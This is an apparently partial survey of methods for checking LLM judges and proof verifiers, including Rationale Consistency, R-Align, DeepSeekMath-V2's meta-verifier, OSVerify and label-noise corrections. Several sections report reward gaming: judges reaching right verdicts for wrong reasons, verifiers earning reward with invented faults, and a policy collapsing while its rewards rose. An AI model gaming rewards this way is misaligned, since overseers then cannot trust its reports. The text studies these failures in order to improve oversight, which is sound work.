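Coding 100 justifications from each of 19 models would require 1,900 readings. *Rationale Consistency*, a measure Wang, Liu and colleagues propose, avoids this by reusing reasons that people have already written. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the collection these reasons come from. For each prompt, three to five annotators chose the better of two responses and justified their choice in one or two sentences.

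The score takes five steps:

1. GPT-5 splits the annotators' comments into separate points. It keeps specific criticisms, merges duplicates, and drops remarks that are vague or conflict with one another.
2. The judge lists its own reasons, most important first, and then gives its verdict. Every judge has to list the same number of reasons, such as five.
3. Another model, Qwen3 Plus, scores from 0 to 1 how well each of the judge's reasons covers each human point. A reason that is vague or contradicts the point scores 0.
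4. A program matches each human point to at most one of the judge's reasons, and each reason to at most one point, so that the total score is as high as possible.
5. The program divides this total by the number of human points and averages the results over all comparisons.

As a formula, for *N* comparisons,

Rationale Consistency = (1/*N*) × Σ (*S* / *h*),

where *S* is the best total score for a comparison and *h* is its number of human points.

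The one-to-one rule stops a broad reason, such as "the first response ignores the instructions", from counting as a match for several points. Suppose one reason scores 1 on point A and 0.75 on point B, while another scores 0.75 on A and 0 on B. Matching the first reason to A and the second to B gives a total of 1, but matching the first to B and the second to A gives 1.5, so the program uses the second arrangement.

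The benchmark has 1,000 comparisons, split equally between code, science, general conversation and languages other than English. Each has three to seven human points, averaging 4.4. The researchers checked 93 of GPT-5's lists and found them faithful to the original comments.

The advertisements for Tips show how the scoring works. Both o3 and o3-mini preferred the second response, as the annotators did.

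| Human point | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| The first response leaves out the name "Tips" | Missed | Found |
| The first response uses hashtags, which don't suit advertisements | Missed | Missed |
| The first response exceeds 100 characters | Missed | Found |
| The second response leaves out the idea of playing in advance | Missed | Found |
| Score | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

The last point is a fault in the better response, so a judge must also criticise the winner to get full marks. The example also shows that writing the list and matching reasons to it both involve judgement. Whether hashtags suit an advertisement is a matter of taste, yet o3 lost a quarter of the marks for not objecting to them. The matching instructions allow 0.25 for a reason that only touches on a point. o3-mini's remark about the heading mentioned the character limit, so a more generous matcher might have given it 0.25,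 raising o3-mini's score from 0% to 6%.

Wang, Liu and colleagues found that 19 models had similar verdict accuracy, roughly 76% to 82%, but their Rationale Consistency ranged from about 0.2 to nearly 0.4. GPT-5 scored 0.359 and o3-mini scored 0.205. There were 4.4 human points on average, so these scores are like fully recovering about 1.6 and 0.9 of them. o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash also scored well below the equally accurate Gemini 3 Pro on consistency. The researchers give such judges as examples of "deceptive alignment", their term for a right verdict with a wrong reason.

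The formula counts only how many human points the judge recovered, so false reasons don't lower the score. A judge that adds three invented faults to two real ones scores the same as one that adds three valid points the annotators didn't make. A judge limited to five reasons also can't score 1.0 on the longest lists, because it can match at most five of seven human points. A best score near 0.4 would be easier to interpret next to the score of a person who hadn't helped to write the lists.

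### Training judges on human reasons

The previous comparison of judges trained with and without human reasons used a related score, *average precision*, as the reward. This score is higher when a judge lists the matching reasons first. For each matching reason, it takes the share of reasons up to and including that one that match, then adds these shares and divides by the number of human points. With four human points, a judge whose first and third reasons match gets (1/1 + 2/3) / 4, or 0.42. If the fourth and fifth match instead, it gets (1/4 + 2/5) / 4, or 0.16.

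The reward multiplies this figure by 1 if the verdict is right and by 0 if it is wrong. Adding the two numbers instead lets a judge earn credit for its reasons even when its verdict is wrong. The verdict and the reasons disagreed in 16.5% of cases with addition, compared with 0.9% with multiplication.

| Judge | Rationale Consistency, main benchmark | Rationale Consistency, creative writing |
|---|---|---|
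| Before training | 0.251 | 0.239 |
| Trained on verdicts only | 0.211 | 0.168 |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 0.372 | 0.253 |

Training on verdicts alone lowered both scores. Training on reasons raised the first score by 12 points, but the training data came from the same collection as the benchmark behind that score. On creative writing, which a different group annotated, the gain was 1.4 points over 207 comparisons and may be due to chance.

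After the judge was trained on reasons, another model classified 98.7% of its reasons as citing concrete evidence. But the judge recovered only 37% of the points on the human lists. Most of its specific reasons therefore matched nothing on those lists, and the score doesn't measure whether they were valid.

### R-Align

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares a judge's justification with a reference justification and passes or fails it as a whole. A model first picks out the decisive factors in the reference, such as a factual error in one response, then checks whether the judge's justification explicitly names them. If the reference cites a calculation error and the judge cites poor tone, the judge's justification fails, even if both prefer the same response.

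They define *spurious correctness* as the share of right verdicts whose justifications fail this check. Their *fidelity score* is the share of all verdicts that are right and have an accepted justification, so

fidelity = accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness).

The table shows results on HelpSteer3.

| Judge | Accuracy | Spurious correctness | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% | 73.7% |
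| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (with reasoning) | 79.9% | 12.5% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 (with reasoning) | 76.0% | 11.7% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5 (chat version) | 77.5% | 20.5% | 61.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.5% | 37.9% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 30.6% |

Rationale Consistency and R-Align both tested GPT-5 against HelpSteer3's human comments, but their results differ widely. In Rationale Consistency, GPT-5 recovered 36% of the human points. R-Align accepted 88% of the justifications GPT-5 gave for its right verdicts when it used reasoning. The samples and model settings may differ, and R-Align leaves out wrong verdicts, but much of the gap probably comes from the scoring. Rationale Consistency gives full marks only for finding every human point, whereas R-Align requires only the decisive ones. A low Rationale Consistency score therefore doesn't mean that most of a judge's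 right verdicts have wrong reasons.

Gemini 3 Pro's lead is hard to interpret because the same model wrote the references and did the checking. For HelpSteer3, it merged three annotators' comments into one justification. RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference record only which response is better, so Gemini was given the right answer and wrote a justification for it. Results on those two benchmarks therefore measure agreement with Gemini's reasons rather than human ones. On PPE-Preference, Gemini was less accurate (62.7%) than most other judges, but its spurious correctness was by far the lowest, at 1.6%.

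Lai and colleagues also trained judges, rewarding them only when both the verdict and the justification passed. To save money, they used gpt-oss-120b to do the checking during training. Training Qwen3-14B on verdicts alone raised its accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised spurious correctness from 40.0% to 46.9%. Training it on both verdicts and justifications raised accuracy to 76.3% and lowered spurious correctness to 29.2%.

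They then used these and other judges to train a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, and measured its average score on eight benchmarks. The score rose from 53.9 to 59.4 with the 14B judge trained on verdicts, and to 61.7 with the one trained on both. With RRM-32B, which is about as accurate a judge as the untrained Qwen3-14B, the trained model's performance collapsed even though its rewards kept rising.

Across the judges, fidelity correlated with the trained model's average score at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark, while accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38. Most of this gap comes from one judge, RRM-32B. Without it, the published figures give correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy. Fidelity is still the better predictor, but we can't tell by how much from the six remaining judges, which are all based on Qwen3. RRM-32B shows that two judges with nearly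 equal accuracy can have very different effects in training.

### Valid reasons that nobody wrote down

Neither method gives credit for a valid reason that is missing from the reference. Such reasons seem to be common. Among the model annotations that Kasner and colleagues judged correct, only 24% of the text overlapped with human annotations of the same category, and only 51% overlapped with human annotations of any category. Scoring the models against the human annotations would have marked much of their correct work as wrong.

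A valid point can be lost even when an annotator wrote it down. In one HelpSteer3 comparison, a user claimed that "Geoffrey Hurd" had admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher, and one response assumed that the user meant Geoffrey Howe. An annotator remarked that the first name should have been Douglas, since Douglas Hurd was another of Thatcher's ministers. GPT-5 dropped this remark as irrelevant when it split the comments into points. As the judge, GPT-5 raised Douglas Hurd itself and got no credit, though it still scored 100% because its other reasons covered all three points on the list.

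The human comments are also short. HelpSteer3's instructions asked annotators to justify each choice in 10 to 50 words, although the lists also draw on their separate comments on each response. The annotators' weighted kappa of 0.89, which looks high, measures agreement on their preferences rather than their reasons. Annotators can agree that one response is better while each mentions a different fault. Wang, Zeng and colleagues also kept only the three annotations that agreed best for each comparison, and excluded comparisons where even those three differed widely.

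Wang, Liu and colleagues tested whether their results depended on the model that did the matching. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced Qwen3 Plus, the judges' average scores barely changed (R² = 0.983, with a typical difference of 0.006). They also compared nine judges on the creative-writing benchmark, which had different annotators, and found a similar ranking (rank correlation 0.85). These checks support using the score to compare judges, but they don't show how many unmatched reasons are valid or whether individual matches are right, since two matchers can make the same mistakes.

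Preparing the lists may also have helped GPT-5 as a judge. Of the nine judges, it ranked first on the benchmark whose lists it had prepared and third on creative writing, where Gemini 3 Flash had edited the comments. But skill could also explain the difference, since Claude Sonnet 4.5, which ranked first on creative writing, is known to be strong at it.

Lai and colleagues did compare their checker, Gemini, with people on 53 of the judge Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts, and its decisions had an F1 of 0.90 against the human ones. If 60% of the justifications deserved to pass, an estimate from Gemini's own figures for that judge, a checker that passed everything would have an F1 of 0.75. The test therefore gives some support to the checker, but it covers one judge on one benchmark and assumes Gemini's references are correct.

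They acknowledge that a right verdict can have several valid justifications, but argue that this rarely matters because strong models almost always pass the check. This argument is more convincing for HelpSteer3, where the references come from human comments, than for the other two benchmarks, where strong models may pass because they tend to give the same kinds of reasons as Gemini.

A team can combine matching with hand coding by having people read the unmatched reasons and a sample of the matched ones. Suppose experts list 100 faults in a set of responses, and a detector gives 150 reasons, of which 60 match the list. The detector has found 60% of the listed faults, and coders have 90 unmatched reasons to read. If none of the 90 is valid, 40% of the detector's reasons are valid. If 45 of them identify faults the experts missed, 70% of its reasons are valid, and it has found 105 of 145 known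 faults, or 72%.

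## Can a second model tell whether a reported error is real?

A second model can often tell whether a reported error is real, and adding one has made detectors much more useful on hard proofs. However, many of the figures for the second model's accuracy come from a third model. The second model also can't find errors that the first model didn't report.

Finding an error requires searching the whole response, but checking a reported one, such as "step 14 divides by a number that may be zero", only requires reading step 14 and whatever it depends on. The verdict "this proof is wrong" doesn't identify a step to check. If three errors are reported, a person or a model can confirm or dismiss each one separately, and the proof fails if any one of them is real and serious.

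Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested a similar idea on 32 graduates. Some answered exam questions directly, some first read two other people's answers, and some also read two critiques of those answers. In high-school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% to 83% to 91% across these three stages. But people at each later stage had more of other people's work to draw on. When the researchers used majority votes to compare the stages at equal total effort, accuracy was 0 to 4 points higher with critiques than with answers alone. With 64 questions per subject, 4 points is less than three questions, so this is weak evidence that critiques are easier to judge than answers.

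The benefit of a second model also depends on how readily the first one reports errors. Suppose the second model confirms 90% of real errors and dismisses 80% of false alarms. The table applies these rates to the 1,000-response example, and then to a detector that reports anything suspicious. It assumes that every flag on a faulty response identifies a real error.

| Method | Flags | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity | J |
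|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example detector | 160 | 44% | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Example detector, then second model | 81 | 78% | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Suspicious detector | 450 | 20% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Suspicious detector, then second model | 153 | 53% | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.73 |

The second model halves the example detector's flags but hardly changes its J. It helps the suspicious detector much more, because that detector's reports contain more real errors to keep.

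*MAM-AI* (2026) describes a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that uses this combination. Its detector, Lynx-70B, catches almost every invented statement, but only 36% to 57% of its flags are right. GPT-5 then rereads each flagged answer and sorts the problem into one of five classes, such as a contradiction, an omission or a refusal to answer. Only contradictions and unsupported additions count as invented statements.

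### Rewarding a verifier for real faults

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, used a second model to train the first. Their detector, which they call a verifier, lists a proof's faults and gives it a score: 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omits details, and 0 if it has a fatal error. They first trained it on proofs that experts had scored, with the reward

format × (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|),

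where *s*′ is the verifier's score and *s* the experts' score. The format term is 1 if the output follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. Nothing in this reward depends on the listed faults, so a verifier that correctly gives a broken proof 0 earns full marks even if it invented the fault.

To prevent this, experts rated a set of the verifier's analyses, and Shao and colleagues trained a *meta-verifier* to predict the ratings. It checks whether each reported fault exists and whether the faults justify the score. An analysis gets 0 if all its reported faults are unreal, and 0.5 if only some are. It also gets 0.5 if the faults are real but the score doesn't follow from them or the wording is inaccurate. Otherwise it gets 1. The new reward multiplies the old one by this rating, *m*:

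format × (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|) × *m*.

If experts scored a proof 0.5, a verifier that also scores it 0.5, but because of an invented fault, earns 1 under the old reward and 0 under the new one. A verifier that finds no fault and scores the proof 1 earns 0.5 under both, so inventing a fault now earns less than missing one.

The meta-verifier does not check whether the verifier missed any faults. It is instructed to accept an analysis that reports no faults, even if the proof has obvious ones. Only the score term penalises the verifier for missing them.

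On proofs held out from training, the average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores were as accurate as before. The same meta-verifier supplied both the training reward and these ratings, so the verifier may have learned partly to satisfy the meta-verifier. Measuring how much of the improvement is real would require expert ratings of the analyses.

In the last two rounds of training, the two models replaced human labellers completely. The verifier analysed each new proof several times, and the meta-verifier ran several checks on each analysis that reported a fault. An analysis was upheld if most of its checks confirmed the fault. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score were upheld, the proof received that score. If none that reported a fault were upheld, it received 1. Shao and colleagues say that the labels agreed well with expert judgments but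 give no figure. Under this rule, if every analysis misses the flaw in a proof, the proof is used in training as an example of a correct one.

### OSVerify

Nie and colleagues built OSVerify (October 2026) to filter AI-written solutions before experts read them. One model, the *proposer*, searches for errors in up to seven pieces of each solution (the whole, two halves and four quarters), always with the full solution in view. In every report, it has to identify the faulty passage and explain what is wrong and how this affects the conclusion. On the 200 solutions in Hard2Verify, the proposer made 672 reports, more than three per solution on average.

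A second model, the *validator*, reads the problem, the full solution and a single report. It labels the reported error as not real, minor or substantial, where only a substantial error is a reason to reject the solution. Its instructions tell it to restate the exact claim under attack and to check that any counterexample meets all of that claim's conditions. Nie and colleagues ran it 16 times per report and gave each solution the score

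max over reported errors of (share of runs that call the error substantial).

OSVerify rejects the solution if this score reaches a chosen threshold. A solution with no reported errors scores 0 and passes.

Because one confirmed error is enough to reject a solution, the validator has to be very good at dismissing false reports. If it had a 3% chance of wrongly confirming each false report, independently of the others, a sound solution with three false reports would have about a 9% chance of being rejected.

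*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* describes a method that rewrites a proof into self-contained parts and checks each one. The rewriting can lose some of the reasoning, so a second model may dismiss a reported error, but only by quoting the passage in the original proof that supplies what was reported missing. It may not dispute the first model's mathematics, so a mistaken mathematical objection stands. OSVerify's validator must check the mathematics, and it is instructed to treat a wrongful rejection as worse than a missed error. When Nie and colleagues added their validator to the pseudo-formalization method on Hard2Verify, the combination caught 92.6% of the faulty solutions and rejected no sound ones. When they used voting instead, every threshold rejected some sound solutions. The set has only 37 sound solutions, so by the rule of three the true rate of wrongful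 rejection with the validator could be as high as about 8%.

### What OSVerify gains

The next table shows each method's sensitivity when it may wrongly reject at most 5% of sound solutions. Nie and colleagues chose a relatively weak model, gpt-oss-120b, to imitate problems that a model can't reliably handle. A zero means that the method could meet the 5% limit only by accepting every solution.

| Method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
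|---|---|---|---|
| One judgment of the whole solution | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Vote of 16 such judgments | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

When each method used about 128,000 tokens (word fragments) per solution, OSVerify caught 86.2% of the faulty Putnam100 solutions and voting caught 41.4%, so more computing alone doesn't explain the improvement. Stricter judging without a second check didn't work either, because rejecting a solution if any of the 16 judgments rejected it exceeded the 5% limit on both Putnam100 and FirstProof-Eval.

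The Putnam100 results may overstate performance, because people wrote all the sound solutions and models wrote all the faulty ones, so a detector could partly tell them apart by style. The gains were smaller on FirstProof-Eval, a harder test with 94 solutions to research problems.

Nie and colleagues also used FirstProof-Eval to test whether checking a reported error is easier than judging a whole solution. They compared the two tasks by *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen faulty item scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC of gpt-oss-120b was 0.68 for judging whole solutions and 0.90 for checking reported errors.

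The first figure compares verdicts on solutions with human labels, while the second compares verdicts on reports with those of a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. If both models accept the same false reports, 0.90 is too high. The first test also counts errors that the proposer missed, which don't appear in the second. The second comparison therefore shows that gpt-oss-120b's verdicts on which reports are serious largely match GPT-6 Astra's, but it doesn't show that those verdicts are correct.

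### Fewer solutions for experts to read

The expert-review formula from the first section gives the number of passed solutions an expert reads for each sound one, including the sound one itself. When sound solutions are rare, most of what the expert reads is faulty, so halving the share of faulty solutions that pass almost halves the reading. If one candidate in a hundred is sound and the filter rejects 5% of sound ones, the FirstProof-Eval figures give 68 readings per sound solution with voting, 45 with OSVerify and 40 with the trained validator. The Putnam100 figures give 65, 32 and 12.

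On average across the three collections, OSVerify let through 46% fewer faulty solutions than voting did, and 57% fewer with the trained validator. Nie and colleagues report these figures as reductions in human reviews. The formula assumes that all reviews take equally long and does not account for discoveries that the filter discards.

The true rate of wrongful rejection may also exceed the 5% limit. Nie and colleagues chose each threshold on the same solutions they used to measure sensitivity. FirstProof-Eval has 35 sound solutions, so the limit allows one wrongful rejection, and the 95% Wilson interval for 1 out of 35 runs from 0.5% to 15%.

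They therefore also tried setting the threshold so that OSVerify would reject at most one of 100 other sound Putnam solutions. If the true rate of wrongful rejection were 5%, a result that good would occur less than 4% of the time. With this threshold, OSVerify rejected 2 of the 50 sound solutions in Putnam100 and 45 of the 58 faulty ones. Voting, calibrated the same way, did not reject any solutions.

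This procedure needs no faulty responses, so a team can use sound ones it already has. If the filter rejects none of 45 sound responses, the team can conclude with 90% confidence, the level Nie and colleagues used, that it rejects fewer than 5% of sound responses. But the responses have to resemble those the filter will later check. The rejection rate on official solutions written by people may differ from the rate on sound proofs written by a model.

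### Errors in research papers

Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify with stronger models on research papers. It found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints they tested, each of which claimed to solve a central problem in its field. OpenAI's own models had missed these mistakes, and human experts confirmed them. OSVerify also found errors in papers under review at leading journals or already published, and their authors confirmed the errors and revised the papers.

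Liu (2026), a co-author of OSVerify, describes two more cases in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. In the first, twelve rounds of checks by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found one. In the second, OSVerify found a major error in an AI-assisted manuscript. After a model repaired the proof, three further AI reviews found no errors, but OSVerify then found another that invalidated the repaired proof.

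These cases show that searching piece by piece can find errors that repeated reviews miss. They don't establish the method's sensitivity, because nobody knows how many errors remain in the papers, or its precision, which would require counting the false reports too. Severity also matters, because the main conclusions of the 11 preprints survived revision, and a filter that rejected a paper for any real mistake would have discarded 11 apparently correct results.

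### Matching reported errors to expert notes

A second model can check a reported error much more easily if experts have already written down what is wrong. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b the experts' notes on each proof and asked it to compare a detector's report with them. A reported error matches only if it names the same step, gives materially the same reason and has support in the text of the proof; otherwise it counts as a false alarm. Experts mark errors only up to the first fatal one, so the detector doesn't lose credit for reporting later errors unless the proof's text contradicts its claim.

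One of the proofs argues that a circle has the shortest perimeter for a given area. Experts marked a fatal error in step 9, which assumes without proof that a shortest curve exists, and a recoverable one in step 5, which mixes up two sign conventions. The rules would give these credits:

| What the detector reports | Match | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| The errors in steps 5 and 9 | Exact | 1 |
| Only the error in step 9 | Basic | 0.75 |
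| Only the error in step 5 | Poor | 0.5 |
| Only an invented error | Poor | 0.5 |
| No error | Wrong verdict | 0 |

An invented error still earns half credit if the proof really is faulty, whereas DeepSeekMath-V2's reward would give it nothing.

The benchmark uses the same credits for its scores. GPT-5.5 flagged 73.3% of the faulty proofs and scored 55.1% once its reasons counted, an average credit of 0.75 per flagged proof. Every flag could have been a basic match, or half could have been exact and half poor, so the gap between the two figures doesn't show how many flags had a wrong reason. Across the 11 models, counting reasons lowered scores on faulty proofs by an average of 12.3 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best overall score, 65.1, which is the harmonic mean of its scores on faulty and sound proofs.

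Kong and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b agreed with experts on 96.7% of these comparisons. When the same model had to detect errors without the notes, it flagged only 38.7% of the faulty proofs. Its accuracy at matching is therefore weak evidence of how well it would check reports on a proof that no expert had read.

Using the credits as a training reward also helped a little. A detector trained on them caught 72.1% of the faulty proofs in a held-out set, compared with 67.3% for one trained on verdicts alone, and passed about the same share of sound ones. The set has only 94 proofs, so the difference is fewer than five proofs.

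### Who checks the second model?

A model that checks a detector's reports has to be validated before anyone can trust it, just as the detector does. A third model could check the second, but then someone would have to validate the third. A model supplied the reference for both DeepSeekMath-V2's 0.96 and OSVerify's 0.90.

Choosing unrelated models doesn't remove the risk of shared mistakes. Kohli found that judges from different companies made correlated mistakes almost as often as judges from the same company. This casts doubt on *MAM-AI*'s argument that its audit shares no blind spot with what it audits because GPT-5 comes from a different family than the models that wrote and flagged the answers.

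Some errors are hard for every model to catch. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested models on deliberately flawed chains of reasoning. The models caught 70% to 94% of contradictions but only 30% to 68% of omissions, which human readers also found hardest. A checker can find a contradiction by comparing two passages, but it has no passage to point to when something has been left out.

A second model also can't confirm an error that the first model didn't report. Training OSVerify's validator did not improve results on Hard2Verify, because the proposer had not found a substantial error in most of the remaining faulty solutions. A more thorough search for errors would have helped there.

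Wen and colleagues saw the same limit when models judged one another's work. They gave Qwen2.5 14B two answers to a hard question and asked it to critique them, then give its own answer. When both answers were wrong, it answered correctly 1.1% of the time. When it instead critiqued two wrong critiques, the rate rose only to 1.6%. Qwen2.5 14B and the other model tested, Gemma 2 9B, are small and old, and current models can probably recover more often by solving the problem themselves.

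### What experts can learn from a sample of reports

The second model doesn't need a third model to check it if experts check a sample of its decisions. This should take much less time than labelling whole responses, since each report gives the location of the suspected error and the reason for suspecting it. The sample has to include reports that the second model dismissed as well as ones it confirmed, or the experts won't find the real errors it dismissed.

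Suppose a detector makes 600 reports, and the validator confirms 300 and dismisses 300. Experts check 50 random reports from each group and find that 45 of the confirmed errors and 5 of the dismissed ones are real. About 90% of confirmed reports are then real, with a Wilson interval from 79% to 96%. This gives an estimated 270 real errors among the confirmed reports and 30 among the dismissed, so the validator keeps about 90% of the real errors it sees. That estimate is imprecise because the experts found only five mistaken dismissals, and the interval for the share of dismissed reports that are real runs from 4% to 21%. That uncertainty alone means the validator could keep anywhere from 81% to 95% of real errors. Reports from the same response may share a misunderstanding, so it is better to sample at most one per response.

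If experts have already passed a response, every substantial error reported in it is a false alarm, so those reports need no further labelling. Nie and colleagues used 903 such reports to train their validator. An error reported in a faulty response may be real or invented, so the researchers used a model that could see the correct solution to sort these reports. When they skipped this check and treated every error reported in a faulty response as real, sensitivity fell by 0.6 to 4.8 points.

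A sample of reports, however large, can't show how many errors the proposer missed. To estimate that, experts still have to read, in full, some of the responses that passed.

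## When a detector contradicts a human label, which of them is wrong?

Either can be wrong, and the odds vary widely between benchmarks. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) rechecked labels that at least one of two judges had contradicted, and overturned 2 of 84 on one benchmark and 28 of 36 on another. A team that always trusts the label will therefore count some correct verdicts as detector errors, but it can't find the detector's real errors if it always trusts the detector instead.

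### What wrong labels do to the measurements

Validation normally counts every disagreement as the detector's mistake. Suppose a detector is perfect, 100 of 1,000 responses contain an error, and annotators mislabel a random 5% of them. If the annotators mark 5 faulty responses as sound and 45 sound ones as faulty, 140 responses carry the label "faulty". The detector flags 95 of those 140, so its measured sensitivity is 68%. Its measured specificity is 855/860, or 99%.

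Nearly all the loss in measured sensitivity comes from the 45 sound responses that annotators labelled faulty. If annotators overlooked some errors but never labelled a sound response faulty, the perfect detector would flag every response labelled faulty, and its measured sensitivity would be 100%. Its flags on the overlooked errors would count as false alarms.

Mislabelling does the most damage where errors are rare, because sound responses mislabelled as errors then outnumber the real errors. The table keeps the mislabelling rate at 5% and adds the example detector from earlier sections, which has a true sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%.

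| Error rate | Perfect detector: measured sensitivity | Example detector: measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 20% |
| 10% | 68% | 51% |
| 50% | 95% | 67% |

In the top row the worse detector gets the higher score, because some of its false alarms happen to fall on mislabelled responses.

This distortion can be reversed if the annotators' error rates are known. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) derives a correction that treats annotators as another imperfect detector. The first step applies the Rogan–Gladen formula to the annotators instead of the detector. In the example, annotators label 14% of responses faulty, and their sensitivity and specificity are both 95%, so the true error rate is (0.14 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.95 − 1), or 10%.

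The second step corrects the detector's sensitivity. Let *a* be the share of all responses that the detector flags and people label faulty, *b* the share that it flags and people label sound, *h* the annotators' specificity and *J*ₕ their Youden's J. With *e* as the corrected error rate, solving the equations gives

sensitivity = (*ha* − (1 − *h*)*b*) / (*e* × *J*ₕ).

For the example detector, *a* is 7.1% and *b* is 8.9%. The result is 0.063 / 0.09, which recovers the true 70%.

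Estimating the annotators' error rates requires a set of responses whose true status someone has established more carefully. If that set is small, its sampling error carries over into the result, and collecting more ordinary labels does not reduce it. Without such a set, one label per response can't determine the true error rate. Choi and colleagues derived this correction but did not test it on data.

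The correction also assumes that the detector's mistakes are unrelated to the annotators'. This is doubtful, since both can easily miss a subtle gap in a proof. Suppose the annotators' only mistake was to overlook the same 30 errors that the example detector misses. They would label 70 responses faulty, the detector would have flagged all 70, and its measured sensitivity would be 100%.

### Why a detector and a label disagree

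Disagreements have several causes, and each calls for a different repair. The examples below use the tank problem, whose correct answer is 110 litres.

| Cause | Example | What to fix |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misread the response | It quotes the answer as 130 when the solution gives 110 | The detector |
| The detector reasoned badly | It claims that three eighths of 240 is 80 | The detector |
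| The detector lacks knowledge | It rejects "110 cubic decimetres", which is the same volume | The detector |
| An annotator made a mistake | The annotator passes a solution with 150 − 40 = 120 | The label |
| The answer key is wrong | The key gives 120, so correct solutions count as wrong | The key and every label based on it |
| The labelling rule is unclear | A solution gives "110" without a unit, and the rules don't mention units | The rule |

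A wrong answer key does the most harm per mistake, because it mislabels every response to the question. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports such keys in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of 2,500 very hard questions. One question is about speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes pieces of text and a target model accepts or rejects them. The question is how often the target accepts a proposal if both models are the same. The key gave a rate below 1, on the grounds that different hardware routines produce slightly different numbers, but the algorithm implies a rate of exactly 1. A detector that correctly applied the theory would have contradicted the key and been scored as wrong. Yeadon and colleagues' physics questions had similar faults in their reference answers.

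### Reviewing a dispute blind

Somebody has to look at the disputed response again, and the way they do it can decide the outcome. A reviewer who knows which verdict came from an expert and which from a program may defer to one of them. The following procedure avoids this:

1. Take all the disputed responses, or a random sample of them, and mix in some on which the detector and the label agree.
2. Remove the labels, the verdicts and anything else that shows why an item was selected, then shuffle the items.
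3. Have the reviewer judge each response from scratch under the original labelling rules and write down the evidence, such as the faulty step, a calculation or a passage from a source.
4. Let the reviewer answer "cannot decide".
5. Have a second person review the items independently, and settle differences before either of them sees the labels.
6. Reveal the label and the verdict, and assign a cause to each disagreement.

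A blind reviewer may miss the same error as the original annotator. Showing the reviewer the detector's justification after the blind decision, as a claim to check, reduces this risk. The first decision should be kept and compared with the final one to measure how often the justification changes the reviewer's mind.

Li and colleagues followed most of this procedure when they compared GPT-6 Astra with JEV, a commercial judge that outputs a verdict and probabilities but no text. Their review covered 990 items: 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, the 350 pairs of JudgeBench, and 240 answers from HaluEval, where the judge decides whether a supplied text supports an answer. At least one judge contradicted the label on 163 items, and the researchers added 20 controls on which both judges had matched the label.

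One member of the team reviewed all 183 without seeing the labels or verdicts, and with the order of the two responses in each pair scrambled. The reviewer could use reference works, calculators and code, but not language models. The reviewer could also answer "both acceptable", "neither acceptable" or "cannot determine", which the table counts as undecided.

| Benchmark | Judges disagreed: reviewer sided with JEV / GPT-6 / undecided | Both contradicted the label: reviewer sided with label / judges / undecided | Controls: label upheld |
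|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 5 / 17 / 7 | 4 / 5 / 5 | 7 of 7 |
| JudgeBench | 1 / 57 / 11 | 4 / 1 / 10 | 5 of 7 |
| HaluEval | 2 / 8 / 0 | 1 / 24 / 1 | 6 of 6 |

GPT-6 and JEV disagreed on 69 JudgeBench pairs, and the original label favoured GPT-6 in 60 of them. The reviewer upheld 57 of the 69 labels (56 that favoured GPT-6 and one that favoured JEV), overturned one that favoured JEV, and left 11 undecided. GPT-6's lead over JEV was 14.6 points by the original labels and 16.0 points after the review, so wrong labels don't explain why JEV did worse. The reviewer never sided with JEV in the pairs that tested reasoning, coding or mathematics.

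HaluEval gave the opposite result. Both judges contradicted 26 labels, and the reviewer agreed with the judges on 24 of them. In 23 of those cases, the text supported an answer labelled hallucinated (unsupported). The sample contains 120 answers with that label, so a perfect detector could flag at most 97 of them, a measured sensitivity of 81%. On the full set of 3,000 answers, JEV and GPT-6 both had a measured sensitivity of about 80%, which may be close to the highest score a good detector could get.

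Correcting the labels also reversed the ranking on the 240 answers. JEV's accuracy rose from 87.5% to 95.8% and GPT-6's from 86.7% to 98.3%.

The main weakness of this review is that it relied heavily on one person, who knew the purpose of the study. The plan called for a second human reviewer, but the researchers used Claude Fable 5.1 instead. An author who had seen earlier overall results settled the 39 cases where the model and the human reviewer differed. The decisions on RewardBench are the least certain, because many of its pairs are a matter of preference and the model and the reviewer agreed on only 58% of items (a kappa of 0.29).

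### What a review of disagreements leaves out

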